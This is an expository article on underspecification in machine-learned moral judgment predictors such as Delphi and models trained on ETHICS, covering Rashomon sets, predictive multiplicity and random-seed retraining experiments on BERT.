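# Underspecification in Machine-Learned Moral Judgment Predictors

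## How models are trained to predict moral judgments, and the question their test scores leave open

A moral judgment predictor is a machine-learning model that predicts the moral verdict people would give on a described action or situation. For "helping a friend" it should output something like "good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" something like "bad". Researchers began to build such models on a large scale around 2020, partly to find out how much ordinary moral opinion a computer can pick up from text, and partly in the hope of steering chatbots and software agents away from bad behaviour. They usually measure a model's performance by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on test cases kept out of training. Two models can have the same held-out accuracy but give opposite verdicts on a kind of case that was absent from their training data. Machine-learning researchers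 call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce two such models.

### From labelled sentences to a test score

Crowdworkers write or read short descriptions of conduct and label each one, for instance as "wrong" or "not wrong". The developers then take a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned patterns of wording from a large body of text, and fine-tune it by continuing its training on the labelled cases. For each case, the model outputs a probability *p* for the label that people chose. The training program computes a penalty, typically −log *p*, and shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The penalty is about 0.1 when the model gives the human label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1. After a few passes through the data, the developers run the model on cases they held back from training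 and count how often it matches the human label.

Testing a model on held-back cases guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. But the held-back cases come from the same pool as the training cases, so they share its mix of topics, phrasing and difficulty, which researchers call the training distribution. A high score is therefore evidence that the model will do well on further cases from that pool. It is much weaker evidence that the model will do well on out-of-distribution cases, the kinds that the pool lacks or barely contains.

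### ETHICS

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. The themes of four of its five parts come from theories in moral philosophy, and the fifth part covers everyday moral intuition.

| Part | What the model must decide | Approximate size | Agreement needed to keep a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 27,000 | 4 of 5 workers |
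| Deontology | Whether an excuse for not doing as asked, or a duty said to go with a role, is reasonable | 25,000 | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what a person did | 40,000 scenario–trait pairs | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs | A majority of 7 workers |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done what he or she did | 21,000 | 4 of 5 workers for short cases; 95% of at least 100 votes for long ones |

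The utilitarian part needs a different training rule because people there rank situations instead of labeling them. The model assigns each situation *s* a number *U*(*s*). If people preferred *s*₁ to *s*₂, the penalty for that pair is −log σ(*U*(*s*₁) − *U*(*s*₂)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as *U*(*s*₁) increases relative to *U*(*s*₂).

Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the cases. The long commonsense stories came from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Where they could, Hendrycks and colleagues collected cases in closely matched sets with different labels. In one pair, a customer who received too much change "instantly returned it" in one case and knowingly left with it in the other, so a model cannot tell the two apart by the word "change" alone.

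Hendrycks and colleagues wanted cases with clear answers. Once a worker had written a case, other workers labelled it afresh, and the researchers discarded it if too few agreed (last column of the table). They also steered writers away from divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual stories from the Reddit material. "I broke into a building" is labelled wrong in ETHICS, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

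Filtering out examples on which annotators disagree is reasonable, because if five annotators split three to two, a test can hardly mark either verdict as an error. But the filter also removes the cases where the boundary of a moral concept is least clear. Suppose a teacher explained "red" using only fire engines and tomatoes as examples, and only grass and sky as counterexamples. A pupil could pass every test drawn from those same objects, and the results wouldn't show whether the pupil calls terracotta red. Hendrycks and colleagues did set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories on which the vote was close to even, but they gave these no right answer and used them only to check whether a model can detect disagreement.

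Fine-tuning on ETHICS is also an example of a training pipeline, the whole procedure that produces a model, including the choice of which model to keep. For most parts of the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues trained each type of network under eight combinations of settings (two learning rates, two batch sizes and two lengths of training) and reported the best score. RoBERTa-large, a language model of the time, reached 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense test, where guessing would give 50%. If two of the eight runs had tied, nothing in the procedure would have favoured the one that was better at judging cases outside the dataset's pool of cases.

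### The Norm Bank and Delphi

The best-known moral judgment predictor is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations. For *Can machines learn morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled these judgments from four existing datasets. Social Chemistry consists of rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Moral Stories pairs a moral way of pursuing a goal with an immoral one. The Social Bias Inference Corpus covers offensive posts on social media. The fourth source is the short commonsense cases from ETHICS, from which contested cases had already been removed.

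The Norm Bank's 1.7 million entries include multiple versions of the same human judgments. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb but accounts for roughly 1.45 million entries because Jiang and colleagues reworded the rules. They presented an action alone, then with its background, then as a question. They also turned rules into their opposites, so that "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" calls for the answer "no, it is kind", and varied grammar and punctuation to make the model less sensitive to form.

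In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the 2025 journal version of their paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe the people who made the judgments as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They relied on the source datasets' papers for this description because they had no access to the original annotators. They also acknowledge that the Norm Bank has too few cases that weigh a monstrous act against some benefit, such as genocide "for greater good". A dataset can therefore lack cases that hardly anyone disagrees about, as well as disputed ones, because people describing everyday life seldom think to write the obvious cases down.

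Delphi went through three rounds of training. It began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network). Researchers had trained a copy of T5 on a suite of common-sense questions to produce a model called Unicorn, and Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Unicorn on the Norm Bank. They chose Unicorn because moral verdicts often depend on knowledge of how the world works. For example, seeing what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. The finished model outputs a category (good, discretionary or bad, or agreement or disagreement with a statement) and a short phrase. For "killing a bear" it gives "it's wrong", for "killing a bear to save a child" it gives "it's okay", and for "killing a bear to please a child" it gives "it's wrong" again.

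Delphi's headline held-out accuracy is 92.8%. In the 2021 results, three crowdworkers judged whether each of the model's phrases was a plausible verdict, and the majority decided. Delphi passed 91.2% of the time on free descriptions and 94.3% on statements to accept or reject, which average to 92.8%. When Jiang and colleagues instead compared the model's three-way category with the stored human label, it matched in 80.4% of free descriptions. The match rose to 93.5% when they merged "good" with "discretionary", but always choosing the more common answer would then have scored 66.1%. So the headline figure, though respectable, measures human approval on familiar kinds of case, which is a looser standard than "93% correct" suggests.

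General-purpose models given no examples scored lower than it did: GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 60.2%, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that such models have little moral sense of their own. That is doubtful, because GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its input included thirty solved examples, which are more likely to show a model what sort of answer the test requires than to give it a moral sense it lacked. General-purpose models have also improved a lot since then. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates current ones as probably above the median human in moral reasoning.

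Testing methods have changed less than the models. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one of the papers test the models' verdicts, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or expert opinion. Only 28 check whether a model is consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

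Delphi's variants show that models with nearly equal scores against such a standard can still differ in their judgments. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy directly from T5, without the common-sense round, and a third, Delphi+, with extra judgments on questions that visitors to the public demonstration had asked. On merged categories, the three models scored 93.5%, 93.3% and 93.4%, but Delphi+ made about half as many errors as Delphi on a separate set of statements about human rights.

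### Predicting a verdict and giving one

Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that Delphi describes people's moral judgments and does not prescribe what is right. The distinction is easy to miss because the output "it's wrong" looks exactly like a moral judgment. A pollster's forecast that four in five voters will call a tax unfair is correct if they do, whether or not the tax is unfair and whatever the pollster thinks of it. Similarly, if a moral judgment predictor's annotators share a prejudice, the accurate output repeats it, and a model that gave the better moral verdict would score lower.

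Delphi's designers trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the principles behind people's moral judgments by collecting many of them and looking for a pattern. Rawls later held that principles of justice must also be used to correct the judgments. Some philosophers think the pattern alone can support conclusions about what people ought to do, but Jiang and colleagues leave that argument aside.

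The descriptive aim makes the task more tractable because a developer can check a new verdict by asking more people, without settling what morality is. This check works as long as people largely agree. When they are evenly divided, the model has no single verdict to predict, so "what people would say" is no longer a usable standard. This happens at about the point where the labelled cases run out.

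### The case after the last labelled one

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the classic example of a record that fits two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose someone who has never added numbers of 57 or more works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and equals 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so the answer in keeping with past practice would be 5. Kripke grants that the suggestion is wild, but asks what fact about the person makes it false. Citing a general instruction the person learned, such as a method of counting, does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.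 The sceptic also allows the person a perfect memory and full access to their own mind. The puzzle is therefore about what fixes the meaning of "plus", and would remain even if there were no limits on what anyone could find out.

The same problem can arise in moral judgment with rules less strange than quus. Take a set of labelled cases about deception. In each case labelled wrong, the lie harmed the person deceived, who would also have objected on finding out. In each case labelled acceptable, such as a surprise party, there was neither harm nor objection. The labels fit both the rule that deception is wrong when it harms the deceived and the rule that it is wrong when the deceived would object. Now suppose a son tells his dying mother that his brother is well, when the brother has died. The lie comforts her and she never learns the truth, but she would have wanted to know it. The lie is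 acceptable under the first rule and wrong under the second. A learner with any preference for simple rules would reject quus, but thoughtful people hold each of these rules about lying. Annotators might well disagree about the son, in which case a filter like the one in ETHICS would have removed the example that could distinguish the rules.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models, with the training distribution in place of the person's past sums. They conclude that held-out accuracy is not enough to show that a model has acquired a rule. In their example, models that were nearly perfect on sums of the length they had trained on collapsed on longer ones. This was plainly an error because arithmetic has an answer key for sums of any length, but nobody has such a key for the son's lie.

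Ordinary testing found the collapse without any sceptical argument, which shows the difference between an empirical claim and a philosophical one. The empirical claim is that moral judgment predictors with equal held-out accuracy give different verdicts on other cases. Anyone can test it by training several models, giving them the same new cases and counting the disagreements. The philosophical claim is that nothing about a model, including its training data, verdicts and weights, determines which moral concept it has learned. Counting disagreements cannot settle this second claim. Even if ten models agreed on every new case, a sceptic could still ask whether they had all learned the concept "wrong" or a very similar one. And if two models disagreed, it might be only because one had learned the concept and the other had made a mistake.

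We can measure the divergence between equally accurate models and compare it with the disagreements among human judges. The question is what this comparison shows about whether any of the models has a determinate moral concept, meaning one whose correct application is settled for new cases, except borderline ones, as well as for cases people have already judged.

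## Why equal test accuracy does not fix verdicts on new cases

A held-out test measures average performance on one mix of cases. Many different models can have the same average, and a training run returns just one of them. The test accuracy of two equally accurate models limits how often they can disagree. That limit is low for cases like those in the test, higher for kinds of case that the test rarely contains, and absent for kinds that it doesn't contain.

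### One score, many models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set the problem out formally. They start from the training distribution, P, which gives every possible labelled case a probability of turning up in the data. A model's predictive risk is its average penalty on cases from P:

*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

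Here *x* is a described case, *y* is the label people gave it, *f*(*x*) is the model's verdict, and ℓ is the penalty for that verdict when the label is *y*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

A training pipeline searches a large class of possible models for one with low risk, then checks the result on held-out cases from P. The near-optimal set contains all the models the pipeline could return that have about the same low risk. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if this set has many members. By this definition, two networks with different weights but identical verdicts on every conceivable case count as two members, which is harmless. Underspecification becomes a problem when members behave differently on cases from another distribution, because the held-out test cannot distinguish them.

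D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Their model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease, and *D*, the number of days that person stays infectious. In a population of *N* people, of whom *S* are still susceptible and *I* are infected, there are β*IS*/*N* new infections and *I*/*D* recoveries each day. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the infected group grows at the rate β − 1/*D*. The early case counts therefore determine only this difference, not β and *D* separately.

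If the difference is 0.2 per day, infections double about every three and a half days. An infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7 and one of 20 days with β = 0.25 both fit this growth. In a city of a million people, the shorter period leads to a peak of about 45,000 people infected at once, and the longer one to about 478,000. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of forecasts whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program started. The form of the model did not cause the gap, since they had generated the data from the same equations. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using information from outside the case counts, such as the course of the infection in individual patients and how often people meet.

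D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple two-layer neural network in which the lower layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the upper layer. When the networks and the dataset are very large, two such networks with different random lower layers have indistinguishable test errors, yet the functions they compute are nearly as different as those errors permit. The researchers could therefore construct a small shift in the test inputs that roughly tripled one network's error and barely affected the other's. They tailored the shift to the first network's random weights, so the result proves that networks with equal scores can differ greatly, but not that the difference will appear on ordinary new cases.

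Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure from DNA can use one or another of them with much the same result. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that used different variants and performed about equally well on British test subjects. Their performance varied far more on non-British subjects, and a predictor's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135). The usual method of choosing variants did slightly better than the rest on British subjects but no better on non-British subjects.

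### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

If two models each give the wrong verdict on a share *e* of cases from P, they can disagree on at most 2*e* of the cases. Each case has only one correct label, so at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, and their errors together cover at most 2*e* of the cases. The models disagree on the full 2*e* if they never err on the same case, and they never disagree if they make identical errors.

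Delphi is wrong on 7.2% of test cases, so another model with the same 92.8% accuracy could disagree with it on up to 14.4% of them. The disagreements could also be concentrated in one kind of case. If that kind makes up 1% of the test, one model could get all of those cases right and the other could get them all wrong, and both could still score 92.8% overall.

These figures treat 7.2% as the rate of mismatch with a single correct label, but Jiang and colleagues' raters might have accepted either of two conflicting phrases as plausible. Delphi's merged categories differ from the stored labels 6.5% of the time, which gives a ceiling of 13%.

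Now give the same two models cases from a different distribution, Q. A case that is three times as common under Q as under P counts three times as much towards the total. The share of disagreements under Q is therefore at most

2*e* × the largest value of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)

If two models each have a 7.2% error rate on the test distribution P, they can disagree on at most 14.4% of cases from P. On a new distribution Q, they can disagree on at most 43% of cases if no case is more than three times as common as under P. If cases can be seven times as common, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits disagreement. If Q contains cases that never occur under P, the ratio of frequencies has no upper limit, and the models may disagree on every one of those cases.

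On familiar cases, models often disagree much less than the maximum possible. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021; a different team from Delphi's) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. The pairs disagreed on a share of test images close to their error rate *e*, about half the maximum. The researchers' explanation is that such networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that when 70% of them choose a label, that label is correct about 70% of the time. A second network therefore matches the first about as often as the true label does. If this held for Delphi, two copies trained with different seeds would disagree on roughly 7% of ordinary test cases.

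The relation carried over to some kinds of unfamiliar image but failed for others, for example when pretrained networks that had learned from photographs had to classify sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, and that checking it on a new dataset requires labels. A developer facing a new kind of moral question usually has no labels for it, so low disagreement on the ordinary test is a poor reason to expect low disagreement on the new kind of question.

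### Harm with and without consent

Suppose a dataset about physical injury contains 1,000 test cases. Some are punches, burns and poisonings that people label wrong, and the rest are harmless acts that people label acceptable. None of the injured people consented. A model that has learned the rule "wrong if it harms someone" and a model that has learned "wrong if it harms someone who has not consented" both score 100%.

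The two rules disagree about surgery, boxing and tattoos. A surgeon cuts a patient, a boxer bruises an opponent, and a tattooist pierces a customer's skin. If "harm" means bodily injury, all three are wrong under the simple harm rule but acceptable under the consent rule. Most people would find the harm rule's verdict on surgery absurd, but no case in the dataset counts against the rule.

Suppose the developers notice the gap and add ten consensual cases to the test, all labelled acceptable. The harm rule gets all ten wrong but still scores 99.0%, with 1,000 of 1,010 cases right. The two rules disagree on 10 cases in 1,010. In a new test consisting only of consensual injuries, each of those cases is 101 times as common, so the disagreement rises to 100%, exactly the bound from the previous section. The defect would be harder to notice in a real test. RoBERTa-large erred on 9.6% of the ordinary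 commonsense cases in ETHICS, and one missing exception that lowered accuracy by a single percentage point would hardly stand out among those errors.

Adding consensual cases to the training data as well would help, but how much depends on which rule the model learns from them. It might learn that consent matters, or it might learn "wrong if it harms someone, except in surgery, boxing and tattooing", which also scores 100% on all 1,010 cases if the ten additions come from those three activities. Under that second rule, ear piercing and bone-marrow donation are wrong. Even the consent rule would permit a duel to the death between two willing adults, which many people would condemn. Each added kind of case eliminates some rules but leaves others that give different verdicts on cases less like the training data.

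### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians studied this situation under another name before D'Amour and colleagues wrote about it. In 2001 Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which characters give conflicting accounts of a killing. A Rashomon set consists of all the models in some class whose error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's. It is essentially the near-optimal set, with ε defining "about equally good".

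Choosing the tolerance *ε* takes judgment, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls it "application dependent". In the example above, the harm rule stays in the set after the ten consensual cases arrive if the tolerance is one percentage point, but not if it is half a point. A tolerance of zero would exclude models that are slightly worse on the available data but may turn out better in use.

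Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, coined the term "predictive multiplicity" for conflicting predictions by near-equal models and proposed two measures of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced the chosen model with one near-equal rival. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival disagrees with the chosen model. In their smallest example, four classifiers each get a different 25 of 100 cases wrong. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, which is exactly 2*e*, and the choice of classifier can change the prediction for all 100. In real data on criminal defendants, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one reversed more than 17% of the best model's predictions of who would reoffend. The choice among such models affected 44% of the defendants.

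Ambiguity can exceed 2*e* because it counts conflicts across a whole set of models, and each added model can make new errors. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random elements of training. On a standard set of small colour photographs, the networks were about 86% accurate, so two typical networks could disagree on at most 28% of the images. Yet across a pool, near-equal networks gave conflicting labels to as many as half the images. On an easier set of clothing pictures, the share was usually below 20%. Apicella and colleagues also found that the number of near-equal models is a poor guide to how much they disagree. On tabular data, changing the order of the training examples typically produced more near-equal networks than changing the starting weights, but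 those networks disagreed less.

Most of this work counts conflicts on the same kind of data that established the models' accuracy, but underspecification matters most on other kinds of data. For example, the harm rule and the consent rule have no predictive multiplicity on the original 1,000 cases, yet they disagree completely on consensual injury. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists underspecification as one source of multiplicity, alongside noisy data and randomness in training. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers and proposes a definition that covers both kinds of disagreement. Under this definition, two models exhibit multiplicity if they are similar on every measure used to select them but differ greatly on some other measure that matters. For a moral judgment predictor, the selection measure is held-out accuracy,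 and the other measure could be its verdicts on consensual injury.

### Four problems that resemble underspecification

A model can also go wrong on new cases because it has learned a misleading feature that any top-scoring model would have to use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks around suspicious spots. Doctors had drawn the marks, sometimes using information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored lower. The same could happen with moral stories from a forum. Suppose voters also read the narrator's replies, which the dataset omits, and narrators who reply rudely tend to write their stories in capitals. Capitals would then help predict the vote, and every well-trained model would learn to count them against the narrator. Retraining distinguishes this problem from underspecification, because a misleading feature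 produces the same defect in every run, while an underspecified pipeline produces some models with the defect and some without. Choosing carefully among equally accurate models can therefore fix underspecification, but fixing a misleading feature requires changing the data or accepting a lower test score.

Label noise consists of labels that are wrong by accident, as when a crowdworker clicks the wrong button. It allows more disagreement between models because a higher error rate raises the 2*e* ceiling, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes equally accurate models as common in noisy tasks such as predicting reoffending. But the harm and consent rules diverged even though all 1,000 labels were correct. Asking five more people about each punch and burn would remove noise but would not settle the verdict on surgery.

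Some disagreements between models come from vagueness in the concept of harm rather than from training. Whether a light shove harms anyone may have no definite answer, and two models that differ over it need not have missed anything that better data could have supplied. People do have a clear verdict on surgery, but the data happened to omit it. A raw count of disagreements mixes these two kinds of case. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes earlier research finding that predictions vary most near a decision boundary, the line where a model switches from one verdict to the other. Borderline cases tend to lie there, so researchers should check that people do not find a case borderline too before attributing a disagreement to underspecification.

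A single language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked. Language models assign probabilities to possible next words, and chatbots usually pick among those words partly at random. A model that assigns "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "acceptable" 0.4 will often give conflicting verdicts even though its weights stay the same. Always taking the most probable answer removes this variation, so any remaining disagreement between separately trained models must have another cause.

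### What selects the model

If the harm rule and the consent rule both fit the labelled data, the learner's inductive bias determines which one a training run produces. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one way of generalising over others that fit the data equally well. In the epidemic simulation, it was the starting value of *D*. In a neural network, it includes the architecture, the training settings, the starting weights and, for a language model, everything learned in pretraining.

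Pretraining probably has a large effect on moral verdicts. A model pretrained on millions of pages in which patients thank their surgeons and courts convict stabbers already distinguishes surgery from stabbing before it is trained on any labelled cases. Even if it is then fine-tuned only on non-consensual injuries, it might well apply the consent rule to new cases.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that influences from pretraining survive later training. They studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a chatbot's possible answers. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants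 of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The scores for one-word answers show a leaning in values, not opposite verdicts on a moral case, but that leaning did not come from the preference data.

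The selection need not be arbitrary. Ganesh and colleagues divide developers' choices into intentional ones, made with an understanding of their effects, conventional ones, made out of habit or convenience, and arbitrary ones, such as the random seed. They add that most real choices are mixtures. Delphi's developers chose Unicorn as its base intentionally, but they picked the learning rate and batch size from a grid of five learning rates and two batch sizes. This is a sensible way to get a good score, but it gives no assurance about the model's verdicts on surgery or boxing.

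If most developers make the same conventional choices, such as starting from the same few pretrained models, their predictors may agree on a new case even though the labelled data leave the verdict undetermined. Agreement between predictors is therefore weak evidence that the data determined their verdict.

Some philosophers and computer scientists go further and deny that picking any member of a Rashomon set is arbitrary. Jain and colleagues adopt a definition from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on which a model is arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, and every member of the set serves them about equally well. That holds if the purpose is to predict verdicts on cases like those in the test. A hospital that wants advice about operations has a different purpose, and the harm rule does not serve it, however well the rule scored on the test. Selecting a model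 is reasonable if there is some reason to expect its way of generalising to match people's verdicts on the new cases. Relevant background knowledge can provide such a reason. If a verdict changes when a developer retrains the model with only the random seed changed, the verdict was to that extent a matter of luck, because the seed gives no reason to expect a match.

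## Experiments that retrain the same model with only the random seed changed

If two developers' moral judgment predictors disagree about surgery, the cause could be different training cases, networks or learning rates, or one model could be better. Retraining one model with a new random seed rules out most of these explanations. The seed is the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of examples. The data, architecture and settings stay the same, and accuracy on held-out cases usually barely changes, so any difference between the copies' verdicts on unfamiliar cases comes from chance.

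Researchers have run this experiment many times on language tasks, though apparently never on moral verdicts. The closest experiments concern gender stereotypes and people's preferences between chatbot answers.

### When divergence between copies counts as evidence

A fine-tuned language model depends on at least two seeds. The pretraining seed affects everything the network learns from its pretraining text. The fine-tuning seed typically sets only the starting weights of a small new output layer and the order of the labelled examples, so copies that differ only in this seed start with the same pretrained weights.

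D'Amour and colleagues apply three checks to any divergence between copies. First, the variation must be large compared with either the variation on the ordinary test or the gaps between different types of model. Second, held-out accuracy must not predict the variation. If it did, the copies would not be equally good, and the developer could solve the problem by keeping the top scorer. Third, the copies must differ systematically. A copy that has learned a different rule should go wrong on many cases of the same kind, whereas random errors would be scattered.

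It is important to check whether differences between runs are systematic, because changing the seed also produces differences that are only chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) trained the same image classifier 60,000 times. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst on the ordinary test. But when Jordan split the test in half, the best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, because they had done well on particular images by chance.

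Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on photographs and estimated how much their accuracy varied after subtracting the variation due to chance. The standard deviation was only 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 points on sketches. Jordan does not know why real differences appear when the test images differ from the training images. These differences in average accuracy are small, but two models with the same average can still disagree on many individual cases.

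Changing only the seed can produce only some of the near-optimal models, so D'Amour and colleagues describe the method as conservative. If the retrained copies diverge, the pipeline is underspecified, but it may still be underspecified if they agree, since a different learning rate or network might have produced an equally accurate model that makes different predictions.

### A hundred copies of BERT

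In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, from the same pretrained weights. The task was to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. On held-out sentence pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

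The researchers then gave the copies HANS, a stress test that checks whether a model relies on a particular shortcut. In the training data, a sentence usually implies a second sentence that reuses its words, so a model can do well by answering "implied" whenever the words match. The shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these swaps, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. On pairs such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "the doctors saw the manager", where the first also does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

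This resembles the case of the harm rule and the consent rule. A rule about matching words and a rule about grammar both did well on the ordinary test, and chance influenced how much each copy relied on each. The resemblance is imperfect because even the best copies had only partly learned the grammatical rule, given that guessing on HANS would score 50%.

Most of the variation was in one of HANS's six main categories, and the copies behaved fairly similarly on the other five. Even within the variable category, all 100 copies failed on passive sentences, scoring between 0% and 4% on pairs such as "the senators were helped by the managers" and "the senators helped the managers". Because every copy failed this way, the cause must be the data, the network or the pretraining rather than the seed.

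The differences between the copies were systematic. Some used sentence structure with moderate success, while others treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 copies. Fine-tuning had led the two groups to separate regions of weight settings with a low training penalty, divided by settings where the penalty is higher.

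D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied the pretraining seed too. They pretrained five copies of a larger BERT with 340 million parameters, then fine-tuned each one 20 times. The 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the ordinary test. Their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests, and models with the same pretraining seed tended to score alike.

The researchers used a rank correlation to check whether the ordinary score predicted the stress-test scores. This correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was 0.07 for HANS, 0.05 for a test with antonyms and 0.18 for one with numerical reasoning. The clearest exception was a test that added spelling errors to ordinary sentences, with a correlation of about 0.4. The ordinary score was probably more informative there because a misspelled ordinary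 sentence is still close to the training distribution.

Scores on the stress tests were also weakly correlated with one another, except between tests designed to measure the same thing. A copy that scored well on HANS was not generally more robust. If moral judgment predictors behave similarly, a developer who picks the copy with the best verdicts on consensual injury learns little about its verdicts on comforting lies.

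### Gender stereotypes

D'Amour and colleagues also measured how strongly their models linked professions with gender. One set of 100 models rated how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each profession, such as doctor, the researchers took the similarity between "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" and subtracted the similarity between "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". A model with no gender association for doctors should give a difference of about zero. The researchers then correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

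The models performed almost equally well at the task, with scores that correlated between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. Their correlations with the employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, so some models' ratings were much more stereotyped than others'. A second set of models, trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to, had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5% and correlations with the employment figures between 0.26 and 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

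More accurate models were not noticeably more stereotyped. The rank correlation between accuracy and stereotyping was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. These models could do well without strong stereotypes, so a developer could choose a less stereotyped copy without necessarily losing accuracy.

A larger experiment confirmed that the pretraining seed had a marked effect on the pronoun task. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all the models. They then trained 25 pronoun models from each of five pretrained models. The average correlation with the employment figures was 0.37 for one pretraining seed and 0.57 for another, a gap too large for random variation in fine-tuning to explain.

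The stereotype experiments are the BERT experiments closest to ethics, because a model that relies on stereotypes may treat people unfairly. But they measure associations between words, and none of them required a model to judge whether an action was wrong.

### How often two copies agree

A range of scores shows the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring copies. Sellam and colleagues also measured how often two typical copies give the same answer. Every pair they compared had different fine-tuning seeds, and some pairs also had different pretraining seeds.

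| Sentence pairs | Agreement, same pretraining seed | Agreement, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| All of HANS | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, only pairs on which the shortcut fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Disagreement nearly doubles between the first row and the last, from 6.4% to 11.7% with a shared pretraining seed and from 9.9% to 18.1% without one. On the ordinary test, the models are wrong on about 16% of pairs, so two of them could disagree on up to 32%. They actually disagree on fewer than 16%, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' copies were wrong on the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary pairs, some of which seem to have been mislabelled.

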